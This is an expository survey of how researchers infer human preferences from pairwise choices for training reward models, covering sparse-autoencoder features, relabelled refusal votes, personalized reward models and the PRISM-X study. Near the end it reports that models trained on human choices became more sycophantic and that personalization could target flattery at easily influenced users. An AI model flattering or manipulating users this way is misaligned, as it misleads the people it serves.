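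The result for sustainability shows why researchers need to read examples before interpreting a feature. Annotators in Community Alignment probably rejected environmental advice because it was irrelevant, not because they don't care about the environment. About 75% of them describe themselves as politically center or left. In one example, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. In another, a beginner wanted help building a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalize environmental advice even when a user wants it.

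### Relabelling harmful choices

WIMHF gives every pair a value for every feature, so a developer who dislikes a preference can find the choices that express it. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained one small reward model on the original data and others on the altered data, then tested them all on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

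The original model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, when guessing would get 25%, so it had evidently learned to prefer unsafe responses. With 1,000 swapped pairs, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Any change in accuracy on other subjects, such as math and following instructions, was within the margin of error.

This is good evidence that the feature picks out choices that affect what a reward model learns, because the researchers changed those choices and measured the result. It doesn't show that refusals caused people's votes. The altered model was also still weak on safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models on the same benchmark, and all of them score above 80% on safety. Movva and colleagues don't report the effect of deleting the pairs instead of swapping them, which would show whether the reversed choices taught the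 model anything or whether removing the bad examples was enough.

Swapping the pairs also replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's. One refused request was for an interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Some developers would want a chatbot to write that story, and WIMHF can only identify which votes depend on that decision.

The decision affects leaderboards too. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's rankings with the same 1,000 votes reversed, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

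### Weights for individual annotators

Community Alignment records which annotator gave each rating, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much each feature's weight varies between people. They assumed that each feature's weights follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ. The weight on using paragraphs instead of lists varied most, with a τ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Its β was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

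The researchers then tested whether learning this one preference improves predictions. They fitted a general model to the choices of less active annotators. For each of the more active ones, they kept all the general weights except the one on paragraphs, which became

weight for a person = β + δ.

They estimated δ from 1 to 16 of her conversations and pulled it towards zero so that a few odd choices wouldn't change it much. If δ were +0.5, her weight would be −0.37 + 0.5 = 0.13, a slight preference for paragraphs. They tested the predictions on the rest of her conversations.

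With 16 conversations, AUC rose by up to 1.1%. With fewer conversations, the method did better when the researchers chose ones whose responses differed most in their use of lists. A developer could do the same by showing a new user a few pairs that contrast a list with a paragraph.

The gain is small, but Chen and colleagues gained even less from personal information in PRISM, where they tried to estimate twelve weights from about 21 scores per person. Learning one weight on which people differ widely takes much less data. Adjusting only layout also avoids personalizing responses by politics, which matters because the weight on sustainability varied with annotators' political views. Movva and colleagues had too little data per person to test several features at once, and no other dataset they studied had enough to repeat the experiment.

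### What the features miss

WIMHF's coefficients are correlations, which are enough to predict what a reward model might learn from the data. But finding out what evaluators value would take further tests, such as changing one feature while keeping the rest of the response the same.

The names are also incomplete. The average correlation between a feature's values and an LLM's judgments based on its description was only 0.33. On Reddit, the names alone don't show whether users like detail. A feature described as long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes is associated with a 29-point increase in win rate, but one described as detailed answers of several sentences is associated with a 10-point decrease. Concise, direct advice is associated with a 31-point increase.

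The results also depend on what the embedding captures. Swapping "cold water" for "hot water" in the advice about the wine stain might barely change its embedding, although it would ruin the shirt. If evaluators noticed the mistake, WIMHF would probably miss the reason for their choice. Movva and colleagues tested whether the features depend on a particular embedding model by repeating the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different one and matching each original feature to the most similar new feature. Most of the matches they show are close, but one pairs a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful act with a feature about brief answers that lack detail. A developer would treat those two very differently.

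WIMHF also ignores the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that this makes predictions only slightly worse on average. Predictions from the full embeddings had an AUC of 0.717 with responses alone and 0.726 when the model could also use interactions between prompt and response. On HH-RLHF the gain was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. Even where the prompt adds little to prediction, it can change what a feature means, as it did for sustainability. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods like WIMHF typically give a feature the same weight for every input.

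The same paper objects that these methods learn features without using people's choices, so the features may have nothing to do with preferences. WIMHF does this deliberately, since measurable preferences should include differences that turn out not to matter. But an autoencoder with 32 features will favor common differences over rare ones, even if a rare one determines every choice in which it appears. Using more features would help, but would also add repetition. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 128 features produced 72 distinct ones with reliable names, while one with 32 produced 24. The length of WIMHF's list is therefore a poor measure of how many things people care about.

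### What LLM judges prefer

Researchers can also apply this method to choices made by language models. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined 27,734 response pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in each pair. The people and the LLMs judged the same pairs, so the measurable preferences were identical and only the expressed preferences could differ.

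The LLMs agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. Claude picked the second response 61% of the time, so part of the disagreement came from the order of the responses rather than their qualities.

Of the 32 features, 18 had reliable names. Claude and GPT-5.1 were less favorable than people to responses that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests, with changes in win rate about six points lower. All three LLMs favored responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over those that focused on flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people tended to favor the latter. People were also more favorable than the LLMs to responses about personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy. A developer who replaced human annotators with these LLMs would therefore probably get a more cautious model that gives more structured advice.

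On Reddit posts asking for academic or legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute this to different tastes. In legal advice, for instance, GPT-5.1 was more inclined than Reddit users to favor clarifying facts and following formal procedures over measures such as lawsuits or surveillance technology. But guessing would give 50% agreement, and reversing every one of GPT-5.1's choices would give about 70%. Tastes could differ this strongly, but an error in coding the votes could also explain the result, so the Reddit results need checking before anyone relies on them.

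The results also show that the study's 32 interpretable features miss much of what determines even an LLM's choices. They predicted those choices with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.66, while a neural network that learned from the choices and also used the prompt reached 0.81 to 0.84. But the network was harder to interpret. When the researchers tried to extract features from it, at most 6 of 32 had reliable names.

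### Explaining a reward model instead

Sparse autoencoders can also make a reward model easier to inspect. The model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues built, SARM, passes a response through the first half of a language model and uses a sparse autoencoder to turn the result into features. The reward is then a weighted sum:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … (one term for each feature).

Only a small share of the features are active for any response, so a developer can see which ones produced its score and can change their weights. When the researchers increased the weight on a safety feature, scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3, so a reward model can be readable without performing worse. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to correct an existing reward model without retraining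 it, by finding and suppressing features that respond to formatting.

These methods explain why a reward model gave a score, but people may have had other reasons for the choices it was trained on. SARM has a feature named "ethical considerations" with a positive weight. One of the three passages listed as activating it is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions, so the model may be rewarding polite endings as well as ethical content. A researcher would have to go back to the evaluators' choices to find out whether they also liked such endings or whether the endings just came with better answers.

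## Inferring preferences that differ between evaluators

Most reward models, principle lists and feature weights describe everyone in a dataset at once. When evaluators want different things, a single description can be wrong about all of them. Suppose 60% of people want a brief answer about the wine stain and 40% want a detailed one. The 50-word answer has a reward 2 points higher than the 150-word answer for the first group and 2 points lower for the second. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second pick the short answer, or about 58% of people overall. A reward model trained on the pooled choices puts the short answer 0.31 points ahead and predicts that each person has a 58% chance of picking it, although nobody does. An assistant trained to maximize this reward would give everyone the short answer.

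A population in which everyone was nearly indifferent would also produce the 58%. A developer can tell the two populations apart only by seeing several choices from the same person. In the divided population, a person's choices on two similar pairs would match 79% of the time, compared with 51% in the indifferent one. The dataset therefore has to record who made each choice, and the public release of HH-RLHF doesn't do this.

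### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the evaluator is, what instructions she received, or whether she was careless that day. The paper proves that with hidden context, and with enough comparisons of randomly selected pairs, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

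Adding a rambling 300-word answer to the other two shows what this does. If there is no noise, people who want brevity rank the answers 50, 150, 300 words from best to worst, and people who want detail rank them 150, 300, 50.

| Answer | Beats 50 words | Beats 150 words | Beats 300 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 150 words | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| 300 words | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

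The reward model ranks the 150-word answer highest, although 60% of people prefer the 50-word one. The 300-word answer changes which response wins even though nobody likes it best, because without it the 50-word answer would rank highest. Evaluators can also gain by lying. If everyone who wants brevity voted for the 300-word answer over the 150-word one, the 150-word answer's average would fall to 40% and the 50-word answer would win. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers who train on preferences thereby adopt a voting rule, even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

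Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Mentioning them then raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but responses that mention them lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They don't claim that the average is always the better guide, since a few people with extreme preferences can have a lot of influence on it.

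Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean reward μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Training uses the same penalty as for an ordinary reward model. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 64%. A large spread is a sign that people disagree about a response, or judge it by different standards.

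The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which evaluators judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. They measured the share of the variation in rewards that the responses explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. Another version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single value.

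Using the spread can also make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response near the bottom of its estimated range did so 13.4% of the time, but was two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. Knowing that people disagree about a response isn't enough to choose an answer for a particular person, because the model also needs some representation of that person.

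### A hidden vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each evaluator by a short list of numbers, z, which a network infers from a few of her choices. The method has two parts:

1. **An encoder.** A language model turns each response, with its prompt, into a vector. The encoder reads the vectors for several pairs along with the evaluator's choices, and outputs a bell curve over possible values of z. With few or contradictory choices, the curve should stay wide.
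2. **A conditional reward model.** This network takes a new response and a value of z drawn from the curve, and outputs a reward r(response, z). The Bradley-Terry formula turns differences between these rewards into predicted choices.

The researchers train both parts together to maximize

average of log P(choice | z) − KL(q(z | her choices) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the evaluator's choices. In the second, q is the encoder's curve for this evaluator, p is a starting curve that is the same for everyone, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two curves are. This term penalizes differences from the starting curve, so training moves an evaluator's curve away from it only when that improves the predictions enough. If the same short answer wins for one user and loses for another, the network can explain both choices by giving the users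 different values of z, whereas an ordinary reward model would have to give the answer a single score.

The main results date from 2024 and come from simulated users. Poddar and colleagues used an existing dataset to simulate two users, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest one, and removed the pairs on which they agreed. A small reward model reached 74.75% accuracy with inferred vectors and 49.84% without them. The model without vectors could hardly have done better than guessing, because the two users disagreed on every remaining pair. With four simulated users, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%. The experiment shows that the encoder can use a few answers to tell sharply different users apart, but not that real people differ so sharply. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data as a key limitation.

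They did test what happens when users answer inconsistently. When they reversed 25% of the answers given to the encoder, the method still beat the ordinary model. When they reversed 50%, the answers carried no information, and the two did equally well.

### A mixture of shared preferences

A vector such as z can affect the reward in complicated ways, so it may take a lot of data to learn what each value means. A simpler, low-rank model assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few functions, and that people differ only in their weights. *LoRe* (2025) describes a method that learns the shared functions from many users' choices. For a new user, it keeps those functions fixed and estimates only the weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea inside the reward model, where each user's adjustment to the network is the product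 of a shared matrix and a small user-specific matrix.

Suppose two shared functions score a response from 0 to 10, one for detail and the other for friendliness. In practice the algorithm learns the functions without names, and they may not match any quality a person would recognize. The 50-word answer about the stain scores 2 for detail and 1 for friendliness, the 150-word answer scores 6 and 5, and a long essay on stain removal scores 10 and 6. Ada's weights are 0.4 on detail and 0.2 on friendliness, and Ben's are −0.6 and 0.2.

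| Answer | Ada's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0 | −0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = −1.0 |
| 150 words | 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 | −0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = −2.6 |
| Essay | 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 | −0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = −4.8 |

The model needs only two numbers to predict that Ada and Ben will disagree. But it also predicts that Ada will want the essay, because her weight on detail is positive and more detail always adds to the score. No weights on these two functions can describe someone who wants a moderate amount of detail.

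An ideal-point model gives each person a favorite location in a space of qualities such as detail and friendliness, and assumes she prefers whichever response is closer to it. In *PAL* (2024), that location is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share, and a network learns how to measure the distance. Suppose one prototype sits at 0 for both detail and friendliness and another at 10 for both. If Ada's weights on them are 0.4 and 0.6, her ideal point is 6 for detail and 6 for friendliness. Her squared distance is 41 from the short answer, 1 from the 150-word answer and 16 from the essay, so the model predicts she will pick the 150-word answer.

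Either model fails if a person wants something that the shared functions or prototypes don't cover. For example, if a model covers only detail and friendliness, the ratings of a user who cares mainly about sources would look like noise.

### A written persona

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describe each user in words instead of numbers. Their method works from about 5 to 15 of her pairwise choices, some of which it holds back for checking:

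1. An LLM that knows nothing about the user guesses which response she chose in each pair and explains its guess. The method throws away the explanations that came with wrong guesses. It repeats this on ten random selections of her choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the LLM predict the choices it held back.
2. An LLM reads those explanations and choices and writes a persona, a short description of what the user likes.
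3. With the persona in its prompt, the LLM goes through the user's choices again. The method tries ten sets of examples and keeps the one that best helps it predict the held-back choices.

An LLM judge then receives the persona and the examples. This prompt describes one person, who could read it and object, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI usually infers its lists from many people's choices.

The checks on held-back choices are sensible but weak, because there are so few choices to hold back. If there were three, a useless set of explanations would predict them all correctly one time in eight. With ten such sets whose predictions were independent, the chance that at least one would get all three right is about 74%.

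Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with PRISM participants' own statements of what they wanted from an AI, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each pair strongly matched. For the largest model's personas, it found a match in 56.1% of pairs when the statement came from the same participant, and in about 46% to 47% when it came from a random one. This suggests that the personas contain some information about the individual, but also that many are general enough to fit almost anyone. A match with a stated preference also doesn't prove that the persona describes what the person rewards when rating responses.

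### How the methods do with real users

Ryan and colleagues compared all three kinds of representation on choices by 854 real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept only users with at least five choices, prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and pairs on which several LLM judges disagreed. The table gives accuracy on users' held-out choices for methods built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

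| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no personal information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| LLM judge with persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Hidden vector | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Ideal point | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, no personal information | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Same reward model with persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The persona and examples clearly helped the LLM judge. But the ordinary reward model, which had no information about who was choosing, beat every other method that didn't build on it, and adding personas and examples to it made no reliable difference. The comparison somewhat favors the ordinary model because it could train on the full datasets, including people with too few choices to personalize for, but it would have the same advantage in practice. A developer with thousands of choices from similar users would do better to first fit the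 preferences those users share.

The examples may matter more than the persona. When Ryan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, examples alone raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%, while personas alone lowered it to 53.7%. Personas did help the smaller model after the researchers tuned the instructions for writing them, so their effect may depend on how well the LLM writes them. Still, when a prediction is correct, the readable persona that accompanies it may not be the reason.

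### How much data a new user needs

The judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by almost 0.8 percentage points for each additional choice as the number of choices per person increased from 2 to 15. Five choices were enough to make it more accurate than a judge with no personal information. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues got the same performance with half as many questions by asking those whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty about z. On PRISM, the 70-billion-parameter judge was 57.8% accurate when given examples of a person's choices, compared with 53.9% when given her demographics.

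How much a few choices reveal about a person's preferences depends on the data from other people. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when a system that learns shared features and individual weights will efficiently find each user's best response. The users must be diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in which an error in the shared features could change someone's best response.

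The example of detail and friendliness shows why. Suppose that the system scores a response 1 point too high for detail and 1 point too low for friendliness. For a user with weights w₁ and w₂, the error in the reward is

w₁ × 1 + w₂ × (−1) = w₁ − w₂.

If every user weights the two qualities equally, this is zero for all of them, and their choices can't reveal the mistake, however many the system sees. The mistake doesn't harm these users, but it would harm a new user who wants detail without friendliness. The system never learned to separate the two qualities, so it couldn't infer her preferences correctly from a few choices. Choices from one user with unequal weights would begin to reveal the mistake. Formally, Kang requires the average squared reward error over users, prompts and responses to stay above some positive amount for every nearby alternative model that would recommend worse responses.

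When the condition holds, the total loss from giving users less than their best response stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. For a system that learns from stored data, each tenfold reduction in the loss takes the same amount of additional data, instead of ten times as much data. When the condition fails, the total loss grows at least logarithmically for every learning algorithm in a broad class.

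These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The set of users is fixed and finite, so applying the result to new users is an extrapolation. Everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, choices follow a generalization of the Bradley-Terry formula, and each user's best response to each prompt beats her second best by a clear margin. Real users, though, often like two answers about equally. The theorem also doesn't establish how many choices a developer needs in practice. It is a reason to recruit people with unusual combinations of tastes, since more people with the same tastes would add little.

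### PRISM-X

The best test of personalization on real people is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after they had given their ratings. Each person talked with four versions of the language model Llama without knowing which was which:

- the original 8-billion-parameter model
- the same model after training on everyone's pooled PRISM choices
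- the same model after training that also learned a vector for each person, as a weighted mix of components that all users shared
- a model, sometimes a larger one, with the person's demographics or a profile of her in its prompt

Each participant had four rounds of conversation, about a topic of her choice, her values, something controversial and her emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Favorite first response | Rating compared with the original |
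|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual vectors | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on human choices clearly helped, but about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came without any individual information. The individual vectors added 1.46 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That difference was statistically significant, but when participants ranked the four models after their conversations, the two trained models were too close to tell apart. This result is consistent with the 0.13-point gain in predictive accuracy that Chen and colleagues got from personal information in the original PRISM data.

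Using the profiles gave worse results than using no profile, largely because the profiles led to shorter answers. Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts, so this result is poor evidence about the memory features of leading chatbots.

PRISM-X also helps explain why personalization can look much better with simulated users. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the models as that person would. Its rankings closely matched the human ones across the whole group, but it often missed individuals' favorites. It picked the same favorite as the participant only 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32.3% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. A simulated user follows the description the researcher wrote, which leaves out some of the real person's tastes.

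### Why individual data added so little

The small gain could mean that people mostly want the same things, that PRISM contains too little data about each person, or that preferences don't last.

There is good evidence that people share many preferences, since pooled training would have helped much less if participants had wanted contradictory things. For example, Chen and colleagues estimated that few PRISM participants favor shorter answers. Pooled training can also capture some differences indirectly. If people who ask about religion tend to like one style and people who ask about politics another, a model can learn to match the style to the prompt without any information about who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants may have raised the same topics as before, which would have made the pooled model partly personalized already.

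Too little data is also a likely cause. The PRISM users in Ryan and colleagues' comparison had made a median of 22 usable choices from only five conversations, and several choices about one topic reveal less about a person's preferences than the same number about different topics. Chen and colleagues' simulations of people with stable tastes also pointed to a lack of data. PRISM-X didn't vary the amount of data per person, so it can't show whether 200 choices would have widened the gap.

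The evidence that preferences are stable over time is incomplete. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though daily use of AI language models had risen from 5.3% of the group to 32.3%. This suggests that stated preferences last, although people may readily agree with their own words, especially general ones. Participants didn't rejudge the same responses after two years, so the study doesn't measure whether their implicit preferences lasted.

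People were inconsistent even within a single round. When Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of four conversations with their ranking of the same four, the top-rated conversation was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Such noise limits any method and makes a stable taste harder to detect from few choices. Shared tastes and too few choices per person together seem enough to explain the small gain, but they don't rule out changes in people's tastes. To separate the causes, researchers could train on 10, 50 and 200 choices per person, and have the same people judge some of the same pairs again after a day and after a year.

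### What accurate inference could cost

A better model of a person's preferences may reveal things she never meant to disclose. In the Community Alignment data, the weight on environmental advice varied with annotators' politics, so a vector fitted to someone's choices could contain a clue to her politics even if no one asked. The same could happen with religion or health, which come up when people discuss their values and emotional wellbeing. A persona might state the guess outright, making it easier for the user to correct but also easier for anyone else who obtains it to misuse. Researchers could measure the risk in PRISM by testing how well people's inferred vectors predict the demographics they reported.

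PRISM-X participants found personalization more acceptable when it used information people deliberately provide, such as ratings and stated preferences (an average of 74.2 on a scale from 0 to 100), than when it inferred things from sources such as demographics or chat history (52.5). Personalization based on psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable. But these categories overlap in practice, because a system can infer psychological characteristics from ratings that a user gave willingly, and the user may not have agreed to that inference.

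Personalization can also reinforce the views a user already has. Ryan and colleagues warn that a system fitted to one person will learn to tell her what she most wants to hear, and cite research linking recommender systems to the amplification of extreme views. Pooling ratings from many evaluators gives some protection. If some evaluators reward left-wing answers and others reward right-wing ones, their preferences partly cancel in a shared reward model, which can't happen in an individual one. If a personalized assistant stops offering answers that challenge the user, her later choices can't show whether she would have valued them.

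PRISM-X offers some evidence of the incentive. An LLM graded the conversations from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which covers flattery and excessive agreement. The two models trained on human choices scored 0.50 points higher than the other two. Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, by 2.25 points for each extra point of sycophancy, when the conversations were similar in length, specificity, friendliness towards the user and opinionatedness. Pooled training is enough to produce this effect without individual vectors, but those vectors could target flattery more precisely, and the same information could help a system identify the users who are easiest to influence. Personalizing only the layout would reduce these risks but ignore some differences that users care about more.

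## Testing whether an inferred preference is the evaluator's own

A description can predict an evaluator's ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what she values. For example, if she rates three answers in which every useful fact takes 20 words, length and informativeness rise together.

| Answer | Useful facts | Words | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 120 | 6 |

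Two opposite explanations fit these ratings exactly:

rating = 2 × facts − words/20 (she likes facts and dislikes length)

rating = words/10 − facts (she likes length and dislikes facts).

A 40-word answer containing six facts would distinguish between the two formulas, because the first predicts a rating of 10 and the second predicts −2.

### Preferences and errors of judgment

Choosing better responses for evaluators to compare can't resolve every ambiguity. Suppose an evaluator keeps picking confident answers that turn out to be false, even when researchers hold everything but confidence fixed. She may like confidence, or she may want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. A developer who believed the first explanation would make the chatbot sound more confident, which the evaluator would object to if the second were true.

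Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone can't separate preferences from errors. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, p(R), which is what she does in each situation. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce the same behavior. If an evaluator always picks the more accurate of two answers, for example, each of these accounts fits:

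- She wants accurate answers and chooses well.
- She wants inaccurate answers and always picks the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed habit that happens to favor accurate answers.

The simplest account may not be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both turns the first account into the second, so the two are about equally simple. The third may be simpler than the true account, because its program only has to reproduce her choices, without sorting them into wants and mistakes. These results assume a programming language that can express such steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person would be more complex, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects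 each decision.

People nevertheless recognize one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For the evaluator who picks confident answers, a researcher would need only the modest assumption that her choices are a better guide to what she wants when she is better informed. The researcher could then tell her which answer is false and ask her to choose again. If she switches, she probably wanted accuracy all along.

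Evidence about how someone decides can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. She calls in both cases, but an observer who knew whether she was relying on her cards or on Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. An observer could also tell by watching her play when she knew Bob's hand, but would have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

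### What each test rules out

Researchers have several ways to test an inferred description, and each leaves a different gap.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices on new prompts | The description fits only the examples it came from | It may name an aspect that merely accompanies the real cause |
| Predict choices by new people | It fits only the habits of a few evaluators | It may describe an error that everyone makes |
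| Recover preferences planted in simulated evaluators | The method fails even when its assumptions hold | Real people may not fit the assumptions |
| Compare it with her own explanation | It relies on reasons she would find alien | Both may be plausible guesses |
| Edit one aspect and ask again | The aspect has no effect of its own | She may not want it to affect her |
| Show her the description | She disowns it | She may accept almost any description |
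| Change the training data | The choices don't teach the model the supposed preference | People may have had other reasons for them |

Testing how well a description of an evaluator's preferences predicts their choices requires a baseline that predicts them without the description. For instance, an LLM judge given a list of principles can reproduce about 65% of held-out choices, but a judge with no list may do about as well. It also helps to hold out all the responses from some AI models, since qualities that went together in older models' responses may appear separately in a new model's.

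Simulation is the only one of these tests in which researchers know the right answer, because they assign the evaluator's preference themselves. They should check whether the inferred description matches that preference, not only whether it is useful, because CIPHER's descriptions saved its simulated users a lot of editing but matched the assigned preference less than half the time. A harder test would use a simulated evaluator who wants accuracy but mistakenly judges it by length. A method that reports a preference for length would have identified the cue the evaluator relies on, but not what the evaluator wants. Researchers could also simulate an evaluator with no preference and check whether the method still reports one.

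A system can predict people's preferences well but explain them poorly. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, describe a competition to predict people's verdicts on pairs of responses and explain them. For each of five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, annotators could pick either response, call both good or call both bad. The best system predicted 57% of verdicts, against 25% for guessing, but only 33% of its explanations matched the annotators', according to GPT-4o. The runner-up predicted more verdicts than a simple baseline (39% against 30%) but matched fewer explanations (18% against 24%). The systems used small models, so better models might do well at both.

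A match would be only modest evidence, though, because the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment gave much the same reasons as the readers without seeing the applicant's file. Researchers could check whether a description matches an evaluator's own explanation better than it matches someone else's explanation of the same choice.

Editing an answer comes closest to measuring an aspect weight. To test which of the two formulas above fits better, a researcher could pad answer A to 120 words without adding any facts. The first formula predicts that its rating will fall from 2 to −2, and the second predicts that it will rise to 10.

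It is hard to change only one feature of an answer and to compare the result fairly. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, had LLMs answer questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They then found passages that over-explained the reasoning and had a model rewrite them, keeping the answer's position and facts. People preferred the rewritten answers to real answers from the sites in 67.4% of comparisons. These comparisons didn't include the unedited LLM answers, which might have beaten the real ones just as often. The rewriting could also add emotional or vivid wording, so the over-explanation may not have been the only thing that changed. A better test would compare each LLM answer with its edited version, and with a version that a model had reworded without removing the over-explanation.

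Even when an edit changes a single feature of a response, it measures only an implicit preference. If padding a response raises an evaluator's rating, length affects her judgment, but she may be taking length as a sign of care rather than valuing it for itself.

Showing the evaluator the inferred description lets her say whether it is hers, but people can accept false accounts of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to detect swapped preferences, an effect known as choice blindness. Someone who doesn't notice a reversed choice might also accept a reversed description of her taste. Vague descriptions would also be easy to accept, since the personas Ryan and colleagues inferred matched a random participant's stated preference nearly half the time.

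A fairer test would show each evaluator two unlabeled descriptions of inferred preferences, hers and another person's, and ask which fits her better. Existing studies come close but test something different. Bell and colleagues asked people which list of principles they preferred, and PRISM-X participants reread statements they had written themselves. If an evaluator rejects a description that predicts her choices well, the researcher could show her some of those choices. She might see that she had picked the longer answer even when the extra length was only repetition, and decide whether she stands by that.

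Movva and colleagues reversed LMArena votes linked to refusals. Changing the training data in this way tests what a reward model learns from people's choices. Researchers have to measure the particular aspect they changed, because steady overall accuracy doesn't show that the change had no effect. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that training reward models on swapped labels produced no visible change in standard metrics. Reversing the same number of randomly selected votes would be a useful comparison.

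### The limit set by noise

No description can predict every choice, because people are inconsistent. Suppose two people share a preference, and each picks the response that fits it with probability a. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 70% of the time, then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.70,

which gives a = 0.82. A perfect description of their shared preference would match about 82% of either person's labels, not 100%. A description that matches 65% has therefore achieved (65 − 50) / (82 − 50), or nearly half, of the possible improvement over guessing.

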